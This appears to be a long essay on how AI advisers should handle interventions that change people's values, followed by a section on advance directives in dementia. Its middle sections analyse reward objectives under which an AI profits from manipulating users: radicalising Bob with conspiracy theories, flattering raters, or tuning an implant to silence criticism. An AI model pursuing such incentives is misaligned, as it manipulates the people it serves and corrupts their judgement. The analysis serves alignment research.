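Pettigrew leaves much of that choice open. He thinks people have a duty to give each of their selves some weight, and perhaps more to a self the decision will greatly affect. But they may give less to a self they find alien, and none to one whose values they consider abhorrent. If Daniel considers contempt for slower people abhorrent, he can disregard the approval of a future self who feels it. This fits Bloom's exception for moral values.

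The result also depends on how Daniel weights his present and future selves. Suppose he gives every year of adult life the same weight, has held his present values for 16 years and expects to live another 50. His present values then get 16/66 of the weight, about 0.24, and staying is slightly better than changing. If he counts only the years still to come, nearly all of them belong to the changed man, and changing is better.

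The scores also have to be on a common scale. Pettigrew compares combining them to averaging temperatures, which makes no sense if some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. The enhanced Daniel might use higher numbers just because he is more enthusiastic. If his 12 were worth only 9 on the present scale, changing would score lower than not changing, whatever the weights.

An AI that designs the change could exploit this to get the result it wanted by making the new Daniel adore his life. Even if his present self had three quarters of the weight, changing would come out ahead as long as his new self scored it above 34. Weighting ensures that the present self's score counts, but a high enough score from the new self can still outweigh it. The AI should set aside any part of the new score that comes from a general increase in enthusiasm, if it can tell which part that is.

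### Whether anyone can agree in advance

DeGrazia's test would let people change almost any trait if they autonomously identify with the change. *Identification with Change* (Krag 2023) uses Paul's work to argue that people have little prospect of autonomously identifying with some transformations. If so, many of the core traits that DeGrazia calls alterable would be inviolable in practice, though not in principle. Daniel might say that he identifies with the man he would become, but he may be identifying only with a flattering picture of that man.

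Krag's argument is persuasive when nobody has been through the change, but less so when the person knows someone who already has the trait they would gain. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail. He knows that spending more time with her will gradually change his values, and he wants that. Giang seems to identify with the change quite well without knowing how it will feel. Daniel could likewise endorse becoming more patient, because he has met patient people. Krag's argument is therefore a reason to preserve a trait against some changes but not others, and an AI would have to apply it to each proposed change separately.

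Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) argue in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* that it can be impossible in principle to choose an enhancement rationally. On their account, a choice is rational, in the sense of serving the person's own values, only if the person has enough relevant information. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience beforehand, and some enhancements would be transformative.

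Someone considering a large change to their intelligence or moral feeling may have no firsthand reports to consult. Plenty of people can describe losing a limb, but nobody has ever had an IQ of 500. Even the first reports wouldn't fully show later people what to expect. Many astronauts have described how seeing the Earth from space affected them, and those who followed still found the experience transformative. It wasn't good for everyone. After walking on the Moon, Buzz Aldrin felt that he had no goal left and struggled with alcoholism for years.

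The argument's weak point is the word "enough". Daniel may have enough information to decide whether he wants better memory at the risk of losing some friends, even if he can't imagine what that life would be like. Informed consent to surgery doesn't require patients to know how recovery will feel. A defender could answer that surgery usually leaves patients with the values by which they chose it, and for the largest enhancements that is a fair answer. But then consent is difficult because the person's values would change, and enhancements differ a good deal in how much they change values.

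Lyreskog and McKeown accept that people can rationally choose such a change if they want to explore or to change for its own sake. They also doubt that governments should ban transformative enhancements, since people are free to make other transformative choices, such as becoming parents or astronauts. They recommend that a wider network of people help with the decision, as support groups already do for prospective parents. Daniel, for example, could talk to his friends and to someone who had turned the enhancement down, as well as to the AI.

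### What the adviser does to the decision

An AI that talks all this through with Daniel may affect the values he uses to decide. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 200 US adults. Participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

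For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with those who read the text, people who talked to a chatbot shifted away from social values and towards personal ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6. These are small to medium effects (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), and most of the shift came from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

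The researchers didn't score which side people's advice took, so the study doesn't show that anyone decided differently. It still gives a reason for care, because achievement is much of what Daniel's enhancement offers, and he might value achievement more than usual just after discussing the offer. Asking him wouldn't reveal this, since participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values had moved.

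Another 2026 experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* by Maier, Wong and colleagues, measured behaviour. Some of its 572 participants served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

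AI advice may still have an effect. The evidence for "no difference" between AI advice and no advice was weak, and the AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Of the AI advisers, 87 per cent affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47 per cent of the human ones. When the researchers asked the model on its own how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

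Participants nevertheless rated the AI as more trustworthy and more rational than the human advisers. In both groups, people who found their adviser more agreeable also found that adviser less manipulative. If Daniel arrived half-convinced, an AI like this might give him better arguments for what he already wanted, and he would probably think well of the AI.

An adviser that is trying to change someone's views can have a longer-lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot designed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. This matters more if training has rewarded the AI for getting people to agree with it.

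### What valid consent needs

Daniel can't know what the new life will be like, but he can consent to the change if he understands its likely effects, knows that he can't foresee how they will feel, and knows that he may come to judge them differently. The AI therefore has to tell him more than the risks and benefits.

The AI should describe the predicted changes in terms that matter to the person now. "You will probably find most of your present friends dull" gives them something to object to, while "your priorities may evolve" is too vague. The AI should forecast how they would rate the new life after the change and how they would rate it by their present values, and explain how much of the difference comes from the change itself. It should also tell them who would profit if they accepted.

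The AI should take just as much care over whose testimony it shows Daniel. Hearing only from people who accepted the enhancement and were glad would be like asking only vampires whether to become one. He should also hear from people who refused, and from relatives of those who accepted. The most useful reports would come from people who described their values before the change, because Daniel could then find those who started out most like him. People who reversed the change could compare both lives, although most of them would be people it hadn't suited. If nobody has had the enhancement, the AI should say so. It shouldn't substitute a simulated message from Daniel's future self, which would only be the AI's own forecast in a more persuasive form.

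Whether the AI should also make a recommendation depends on how far the answer turns on the weights. The figures for Ruth and for the last row are invented:

| Case | Staying | Changing, by present values | Changing, by new values | Changing wins if the present self's weight is | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's implant | 2 | 6 | 7 | anything | Recommend it |
| Daniel's enhancement | 10 | 2 | 12 | below 0.2 | Explain the trade-off and make no recommendation |
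| Pettigrew's unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 12 | above 0.93 | Warn against it |
| A worse enhancement | 10 | 2 | 6 | nothing | Recommend against it |

The AI should also hold back when it has no data on comparable people, or when most of the predicted satisfaction would come from a general rise in enthusiasm. It can still warn Daniel about particular dangers. If he presses it for an answer, it can say that he should stay as he is unless he is willing to give the man he would become more than four fifths of the say in the decision.

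An AI can influence someone without making a recommendation, as the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study did. Daniel should write down what he cares about before the first conversation, and he shouldn't give his answer at the end of one. The effect in that study had faded by the next task, within a session that typically lasted about half an hour. For a decision this large, he could easily wait a few weeks, reread what he wrote, and talk to someone who has no stake in the answer.

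## Choosing the AI's objective when its actions change the person's values

What the AI tells Daniel will depend on what its designers trained it to achieve. Suppose it earned a higher score whenever people ended up pleased with what it had done. It could then raise its score by giving people more of what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than continually encouraging them to eat well, so it soothes Alice, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome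 when she gave the instruction.

The assistant need not have planned this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. An AI that can change brains has more direct ways to do the same thing, such as raising the current in Ruth's implant.

### A model in which values can change

Engineers often describe an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, *S*, a set of actions, *A*, a rule, *T*, that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function, *R*, that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score over a number of steps called the horizon. *R* stays fixed, which amounts to assuming that the person's standards never change.

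The dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, drops that assumption. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of "cognitive states" and write the model as ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩. Each θ in Θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model differs from the ordinary one in two ways:

- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person's next cognitive state, so the AI's action *a* can change both.
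- Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so the same step can get different scores from the same person at different times.

For Ruth, *s* could include her job and the stimulator's setting, θ could be depressed, recovered or manic, and *a* could be raising the current. A policy influences her if her values develop differently under it than they would if the AI did nothing, even if the difference is an accidental side effect.

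A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. Daniel's enhancement is ambiguous because his present values favour staying as he is and the values he would acquire favour changing. The model already assumes that the AI knows every possible θ, how each one scores every step, and how its own actions would move the person between them, so better data wouldn't remove the ambiguity, and somebody would still have to choose which scores to use.

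### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. Bob scores the two actions like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

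Suppose the AI maximises "real-time reward", which scores each step by the values Bob has at that step. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist and hates it. Each later one scores 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist and approves of it.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI leaves Bob alone | Total if it influences him every time |
|---|---|---|
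| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over more than two steps, the AI does better by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although ordinary Bob would score three steps of this at −300. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, when a change between two sets of values is irreversible, an AI that looks far enough ahead will always make the change if the person's long-run average score would be higher after it than it could ever be without it.

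A defender of real-time reward could say that a penalty of −100 must be too small. If Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would give the first step a score low enough to outweigh all the later ones. But then conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person never wants. In another example, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the same person scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. The person prefers being left alone both before and after, but the AI keeps influencing them because 20 a step is more than 5. An enhancement that only made Daniel more enthusiastic about everything would score well for the same reason.

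A second example from Carroll and colleagues, with the same numbers as Bob's, suggests that the AI should sometimes change people. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, while energised Diana scores it at +100. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way. The designer has to add something about what kind of change each one is. Ruth's implant looks more like Diana's nudge if it brings recovery, and more like Bob's conspiracy theories if it brings mania.

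### Derek the poet

The obvious way to protect Bob is to score every outcome by the values he started with, which Carroll and colleagues call "initial reward". The AI then gains nothing from Bob's approval after he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

Their next example, adapted from Parfit, shows a problem with optimizing for a person's initial values. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score it at −10 a step. An AI that optimizes for his initial values will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as it runs, because his later dislike of the life doesn't affect its score.

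So ignoring a person's later values doesn't remove the incentive to change them, since the life Derek wanted changes his values. There is also no limit to how unhappy he could become, because the −10 could just as well be −1,000.

An AI that optimizes for initial reward can also trap people in the values they started with. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, it would keep him one, and would win him back if he began to drift away. Asking him about his values again every year might not help, because by then he would ask to stay as he was.

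This is a serious risk for Ruth, because an AI that first met her while she was depressed could lock in beliefs that came from the illness.

### What eight objectives would do for Ruth and Daniel

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. We can apply them to the invented scores from the discussion of consent by treating those scores as yearly. Daniel's present life scores 10 by his present values. His enhanced life would score 2 by those values and 12 by the new values that would replace them after the first year. By Ruth's present values, her present life scores 2 and life with the implant scores 6. Life with the implant would score 7 by her new values.

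| Objective | Values that score each step | Ruth's implant | Daniel's enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Yes, at whatever setting keeps her ratings high | Yes, if the AI looks more than five years ahead |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Yes, at whatever setting leaves her most pleased | Yes |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Yes, if she still wants relief | No |
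| Natural change | Those the person would have had by then without the AI | Yes, if a Ruth who stayed ill would want it | No, unless he would have come to want it anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each step, but they must develop as they would have without the AI | No, if it would change her values | No |
| Myopic | Present ones, looking only one step ahead | No, because surgery comes before any benefit | No to one large change, perhaps yes to many small ones |
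| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Yes, if the designer picks her values before the illness | It depends on the set |
| Veto | Every set the person could reach | Only if all of them prefer it to doing nothing | No, because his present values object |

Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand a choice better after living with it. But it gives the person's original values no weight. Even with a single step, the AI would score higher by showing Bob the theories, because he would then rate that step +100 in hindsight. Final reward would also count Chiang, the man who was grateful for his brainwashing, as a success.

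Designers could end up with something like this objective without choosing it. One common way to train chatbots is to have people compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward, given some simplifying assumptions, because an answer can affect how the reader judges it. An answer can score higher by flattering the reader or hiding information. An AI trained this way might well recommend Ruth's implant, but it would then have reason to choose the setting that made her least critical of the result.

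It is more promising to judge outcomes by the values the person would have developed without the intervention. This allows for growth, because Daniel's life at fifty would be judged by the values he would have had at fifty without the enhancement. By then he might have cared less about his career and more about his family. The AI gains nothing by giving him new values, since those values are never used to judge the outcome.

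This still fails Derek. He would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone, so the AI pushes him into poetry. It also works badly for Ruth. She would probably stay depressed without the AI, so the AI would judge her recovery by the values she would have if she were still depressed. If ten more years of illness would have left her wanting nothing, then the more damage the illness would have done, the lower the implant would score.

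Nobody can observe the life a person would have had without the AI, so the AI has to predict it. This baseline is also getting vaguer, because Daniel's life without this AI might still include colleagues who had already enhanced themselves and advice from three other AIs.

The constrained objective forbids the AI from influencing the person, which in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples leaves it nothing to do. Planning only one step ahead prevents slow manipulation, but it also makes the AI overlook harm that builds up slowly. For example, the AI might show clickbait to get the next click because it doesn't account for the gradual loss of the reader's trust.

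The privileged objective is acceptable if the designer picks the right values. Ruth's values before her illness are a reasonable choice if someone can reconstruct them. There is no equally good choice for Daniel, who isn't ill.

### Giving every set of values a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to let the AI influence people only when all their possible selves would agree to it. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of a policy π by the values θ, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. Then π is "unambiguously desirable" if

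EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by some values and at least as good by all the rest. The AI can do this without putting different selves' scores on a common scale. The rule also allows some useful influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but every possible Taylor thinks being stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

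Few cases are this convenient. Each time the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, it scores −100 instead of +10 by ordinary Bob's values, a loss of 110 points. Any policy that ever shows him one therefore fails the test, which leaves only inaction. The trainer has to leave Diana on the couch for the same reason.

Inaction always passes because it ties with itself. Any other policy must do at least as well as inaction under every θ the AI *could* bring about, including those it has no plan to bring about, so a single θ that ranks the policy lower is enough to block it. A more powerful AI can bring about more sets of values, so the rule tends to get stricter as the AI's power grows. An AI able to turn Daniel into a hermit who despises learning would need that hermit's approval before improving his memory. If Daniel had 50 reachable sets of values, and a proposal had an independent 95 per cent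 chance of passing under each, it would pass under all of them only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Real sets of values overlap, so the actual chance would be higher, but adding another set can never raise it.

Ruth's treatment could fail in this way. If she could become so depressed that she believed she ought to suffer, her objection in that state would be enough to rule out the implant that might prevent the depression.

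The rule can also be too permissive. Because it compares options only within each set of values, it would let Pettigrew's prospective parent adopt a child even though he would end up rating his whole life far lower.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also expect the rule to recommend inaction in most real situations. They say this is because inaction leaves a person's values unchanged. That isn't quite right, since Daniel's values will drift whatever the AI does, and the tie is a better explanation. Carroll and colleagues accept the problem and suggest that if only inaction passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is fair for a feed that promotes conspiracy theories, but less reasonable in Ruth's case, because inaction would mean more years of depression for her.

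### Telling legitimate change from illegitimate change

The AI could do more for Ruth if it could tell acceptable changes of value from unacceptable ones. Nora Ammann has called this the problem of legitimate value change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites her for the point that people can change their values voluntarily, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better. A rule that treated every change as damage would therefore be too strict.

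Sorting the changes requires a test, though, and Tan and colleagues see no obvious one. The cases of Bob and Diana show that the test can't rely on the scores alone. Whether the change is voluntary is a natural test, but it is hard to apply when the AI offering the change has spent weeks discussing it with the person.

The dynamic-reward model makes this harder to express because its reward functions score actions and states of the world, not the change from one set of values to another. Daniel might be glad to become more patient through practice but object to doing so through a drug, and the model can represent that preference only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include "meta-preferences", or preferences about how one's preferences change.

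The AI could also serve informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more or had thought harder. This works when a change comes from learning. If Ruth refuses the implant because she thinks nobody can ever switch it off, the AI can correct her and respect the answer she then gives.

It doesn't help with what Tan and colleagues call genuine value change. If the enhanced Daniel no longer cares about teaching, he hasn't discovered a fact the old Daniel missed, so neither is better informed. Preferences can also adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, and giving the person more facts may not change those preferences.

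Tan and colleagues think an AI should aim to meet the standards that suit its social role, as negotiated by the people it affects, rather than target preferences. For an AI that recommends implants, the standards could resemble a doctor's, such as disclosing who profits and not exploiting a patient's despair. These standards are useful for deciding how the AI should behave, but less so for deciding which changes it should offer, because a doctor's standards mostly assume that the patient wants to be well. Daniel is already well, and no profession has agreed on how far an adviser may reshape a healthy man's values.

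### Holding people to their past preferences

A cautious designer might have the AI keep a record of Daniel's values and stay close to it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates what could happen if everyone had an assistant like that. Each of the 1,000 simulated users had a position in a 60-dimensional space of values, and the values best suited to their society slowly drifted. Users explored at random, copied their neighbours and learned from their surroundings, while their assistants pulled them back towards a running average of their own past values.

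The stronger that pull, the lower the users' utility. For a single user and a steady drift, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far the user falls behind:

lag = drift per step × (α + λ) / (λ*w*)

In this formula, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast the user learns from society. With the simulation's defaults (λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), a user stays 20 steps behind without any pull from an assistant. A pull of 0.1 doubles the lag to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120.

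Tomašev and colleagues also tested a sudden, extreme shift in society's values. Users whose assistants exerted a weak pull on them recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull stayed stuck. They kept relying heavily on their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. The researchers suggest an assistant that updates its record faster and relaxes its pull when the user has fallen far behind society.

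The result partly follows from the model's definition of utility as closeness to the values that suit society. Anything that slows people's adaptation to those values lowers utility. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish good drift from bad, and that loyalty to past preferences might protect people if society's respect for human rights were eroding. If all Daniel's colleagues enhanced themselves, his reluctance would count in the model as a failure to adapt.

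The finding is still a reason not to judge Daniel's later requests only by an old record of his values, since he may have outgrown them for good reasons. But if the AI updates the record after every enhancement, it will treat values that it produced as his own. Ideally it would record only the changes it didn't cause, but those would often be hard to identify.

### Governing how preferences form

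Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so designers should control how it happens. In their proposal, the AI still tries to improve a person's well-being, but it may use only policies that satisfy five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires | Ruth's implant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI limits conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values | Avoid settings that give her impulses she then has to fight |
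| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't look back at the end and wish it had gone differently | Check that she would still approve afterwards |
| Bounded influence | The AI limits how much and how fast it shifts the person's preferences, compared with a baseline | Raise the current slowly |
| Epistemic integrity | The AI doesn't worsen factual errors that shape the person's preferences | Don't let her overestimate her chance of relief |
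| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | Prefer changes that she can still revise |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the person judges by whatever values they have at the end. Chiang would therefore pass the endorsement test. The limit on influence is meant to stop the AI from securing approval by changing the person's values, so whether reflective endorsement avoids this weakness depends largely on how that limit works.

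At each step, the AI measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under its policy and under a baseline policy. Each distance has a maximum, and their sum may not exceed a fixed budget. The distance measures how large a change is but not whether it is good, so recovering from depression might use as much of the budget as becoming callous. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when the person's existing path includes something like addiction, and severe depression seems similar.

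Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments. They do not specify the budget's size, the distance measure or the baseline, and they say these choices involve value judgements as well as facts. The proposal does usefully separate the AI's actions from how they are presented in the interaction. Designers and institutions set the presentation, so they could fix the order in which Ruth sees her options instead of letting the AI learn which order gets the most acceptances.

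### A rule for recommending

None of the eight objectives is safe as the only thing an AI maximises. But an AI that offers interventions can leave the decision to the person, which the AI influencing Bob doesn't do. If an intervention fails the veto rule, the AI can still describe it without recommending it.

The veto rule therefore works best as a test for recommendations, applied to a short list of values instead of all the values the AI could bring about. The list could contain the person's considered values now, their values before any illness, and the values they would probably have with and without the intervention. The AI recommends the intervention if it is at least as good as refusing by every set of values on the list. If the answer depends on which set is used, the AI explains how.

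Ruth's implant would probably pass. Daniel's enhancement fails because it conflicts with his present values, so the AI would tell him that and let him choose. It wouldn't push Derek into poetry, because the poet he would become would object. To catch cases like the unhappy parent's, the AI should also warn people who would rate their own lives much lower afterwards, even if the change is better according to every set of values on the list.

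Under this test, the AI gains little by making people adore the results. Scores of 12 and 1,000 from the new Daniel each count as one vote in favour, and his present values can still count against the result. For the same reason, the designer shouldn't reward the AI when people accept an intervention or are later satisfied with it.

Rewarding accurate forecasts is better but not perfectly safe, because it gives the AI a reason to make people more predictable. Tomašev and colleagues also mention this risk. The designer could reduce it by scoring the forecasts on patients whose treatment the AI doesn't control.

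People would still have to make several judgements for the AI. They must decide what counts as refusing, because Ruth's implant looks better compared with no treatment than with the best remaining alternative. They must also decide which kinds of change to rule out even when they are acceptable under every set of values, and which values go on the list. It seems right to leave out Ruth's belief that she deserves to suffer, but it is harder to say whether her contentment with a few close friends is part of the illness. The AI shouldn't choose the list alone, because it could turn almost any objection into a recommendation by leaving out one set of values.

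## When a person's earlier wishes conflict with their later self

A fair list of someone's values can still contain two sets that conflict. While Ruth and Daniel can make decisions, the AI can explain the conflict and let them decide. It can't do that with someone who has changed and also lost the ability to decide. Doctors already face this problem when a patient with dementia wants something the patient had earlier told others to refuse on their behalf.

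### A contented patient

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman called Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. Margo painted the same picture every day, seemed to read her mystery novel in random order, and didn't appear to remember people's names. Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. The philosopher Matilda Carter (2022) retells the story in *Advance Directives*.

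The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, a real woman with dementia, had signed an advance directive before her illness. An advance directive is a competent person's instructions for their later care, and Margo's refused life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has an infection that antibiotics would cure. Her doctors can follow the directive and let her die, or disregard it and treat her.

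The usual legal answer is to follow the directive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, whoever decides for a patient should first look for a directive, then try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and rely on the patient's best interests only if nobody can tell. This approach suits patients who have permanently lost consciousness, according to the entry, because they have no new interests that could conflict with the old ones, whereas Margo seems to have several new interests.

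### Dworkin's argument for the earlier Margo

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, rejects the view that we respect people's choices because they usually know what is good for them, since we also let people do things they themselves believe are bad for them, such as smoking. The view he rejects would give little support to Margo's directive, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in.

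In Dworkin's view, we respect people's choices in order to protect their capacity to shape a life by their own values. Someone with serious dementia has lost this capacity, so her present choices have no claim to respect on that ground. The choices she made before she lost it still have that claim, because how her life ends is part of the life she was shaping. He calls this "precedent autonomy".

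Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he will be appalled once he recovers his senses, Dworkin thinks they should withhold it. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that the right choice depends on whether he was competent when he asked. On this view, only a competent change of mind cancels an earlier competent decision, and Margo never competently changed her mind.

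Dworkin accepts that honoring a patient's earlier wishes could mean letting her die even though she now pleads to live. He allows that there may be good reasons to treat her anyway, but says doing so would violate her autonomy.

Dworkin moves too quickly from the Witness to Margo. Later regret isn't enough to justify withholding the blood, but it could still be necessary. The deranged Witness would regain his old values and have to live with what his doctors had done, whereas Margo will never be able to object to the antibiotics. Someone could therefore agree with Dworkin about both versions of the Witness and still give Margo the antibiotics.

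Dworkin's second argument, in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, is about what is good for Margo. He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels from moment to moment, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life is going as one judges it should. Margo's pleasure in painting is an experiential interest. She can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, but Dworkin thinks the view she once held still determines what is best for her. He therefore concludes that letting her die would serve her interests as well as respect her autonomy.

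The second claim is harder to believe. *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020) describes Jennifer Hawkins's reply that something can be good for a person only if, at the time, it improves her experience or she values it. Letting Margo die would meet neither condition. Byers also questions the assumption that dementia can damage what came before it. If Margo had been a good teacher for forty years, it is hard to see how a few years of painting the same picture would make her teaching years worse. Dworkin could answer that Margo was entitled to think they would, but that argument concerns her right to choose rather than what is good for her.

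### Dresser's three objections

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, thinks Dworkin gives the earlier Margo too much power. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Dresser's slides, *Advance Care Planning*, list several reasons, three of which bear directly on Margo.

There are three reasons why an advance directive may be a poor guide to treating a patient with dementia. First, selves and interests change, so the directive may hold her to preferences she never had a chance to revise. Second, healthy people are bad at predicting what dementia will be like. They tend to overestimate how much illness reduces well-being, and they know little about dementia from the patient's point of view. Third, following the directive could harm a person who is alive now and enjoying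 herself.

Whether the objection about foresight holds depends on why Margo signed her directive. *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) points out that people can learn about dementia from relatives who have it. Some also dread losing their minds more than any suffering. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh says that being happy with the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror for him. He has already considered that he might enjoy it, so that possibility does not make his directive any less informed. But if Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about the fact she based her decision on. A directive should therefore give reasons as well as instructions.

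Den Hartogh also replies to the objection that interests change by contrasting dementia with the conversion of Saul, who persecuted Christians before becoming the apostle Paul. Paul rejected Saul's values, so they no longer determine what is good for him. A person with dementia has only lost sight of her old values, not rejected them, so den Hartogh thinks they still apply.

This is a good reason not to treat Margo's contentment as a change of mind. But it doesn't answer the objection about welfare, because a patient can have a strong interest in something without having reconsidered her life. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh observes that clinicians already tend to give weight to what patients say after the disease begins, and argues that philosophers are wrong to give decisive weight to what patients said before it.

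### Jaworska and the capacity to value

Dworkin and Dresser both tend to describe the later Margo as someone who has pleasant experiences. Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that many patients with Alzheimer's disease can also still value things, and that this is enough to give them critical interests and a claim to have their autonomy respected.

Valuing something is different from wanting it. Carter lists three marks of valuing in Jaworska's account: the person thinks she is right to care about the thing, her sense of her own worth is tied to it, and it matters to her apart from how it makes her feel. Wanting a biscuit is only a desire, but a patient who insists on helping others and would be ashamed not to values helping, even if she forgets whom she was helping.

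Dworkin's test doesn't distinguish between holding values and being able to act on them in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may care deeply about her family but be unable to arrange a visit. Dworkin would say that she can't run her own life, while Jaworska would say that someone else should arrange the visit.

Carter suggests that Dworkin could reply that Margo's present values may not really be hers, because dementia has altered her mind. Similarly, a person on a powerful hallucinogenic drug may express values that have nothing to do with their character, and we wouldn't hold them to those values afterwards. But that person can disown the values once the drug wears off, whereas Margo's may last for years with nobody left to disown them. Carter rejects the reply for a different reason, which is that hardly anyone's life has the coherent shape Dworkin's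 ideal requires, because illness and chance keep disrupting people's plans. Carter would look to Margo's settled dispositions now and give her a painless life-saving treatment.

The three positions disagree about some patients and agree about others:

| Patient whose directive refuses treatment | Dworkin | Dresser | Jaworska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, and still values things | Follow the directive | Treat | Treat |
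| Content, but no longer values anything | Follow the directive | Treat | Follow the directive |
| In constant distress, and no longer values anything | Follow the directive | Her objection from welfare no longer applies | Follow the directive |

It is unclear which row Margo belongs in. She may paint because she likes the feel of the brush, or because she thinks of herself as a painter and would be ashamed to stop. Someone who knew her could learn more from how she reacts when one of her paintings is spoiled than from a memory test.

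If Margo still values things, or if her directive assumed that she would be miserable, her doctors should treat her infection with antibiotics. The case for following the directive is much stronger if she no longer values anything and wrote, as den Hartogh did, that she would object to this life even if she enjoyed it. If her doctors are unsure, treating the infection lets them reconsider later, though a defender of Dworkin would say that every extra month is what Margo wanted to avoid.

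### Whether there is a new Margo

Dresser's remark that selves change suggests a quicker argument for setting the directive aside. If the contented woman is a different person from the one who signed it, the signer was ordering that someone else be allowed to die.

A change of personality doesn't show this, since Margo could be a very different sort of person and still be Margo. Wijsbek and Nys take the biological view of identity, partly because if people were essentially persons, severe dementia would end one human being and bring another into existence without a birth.

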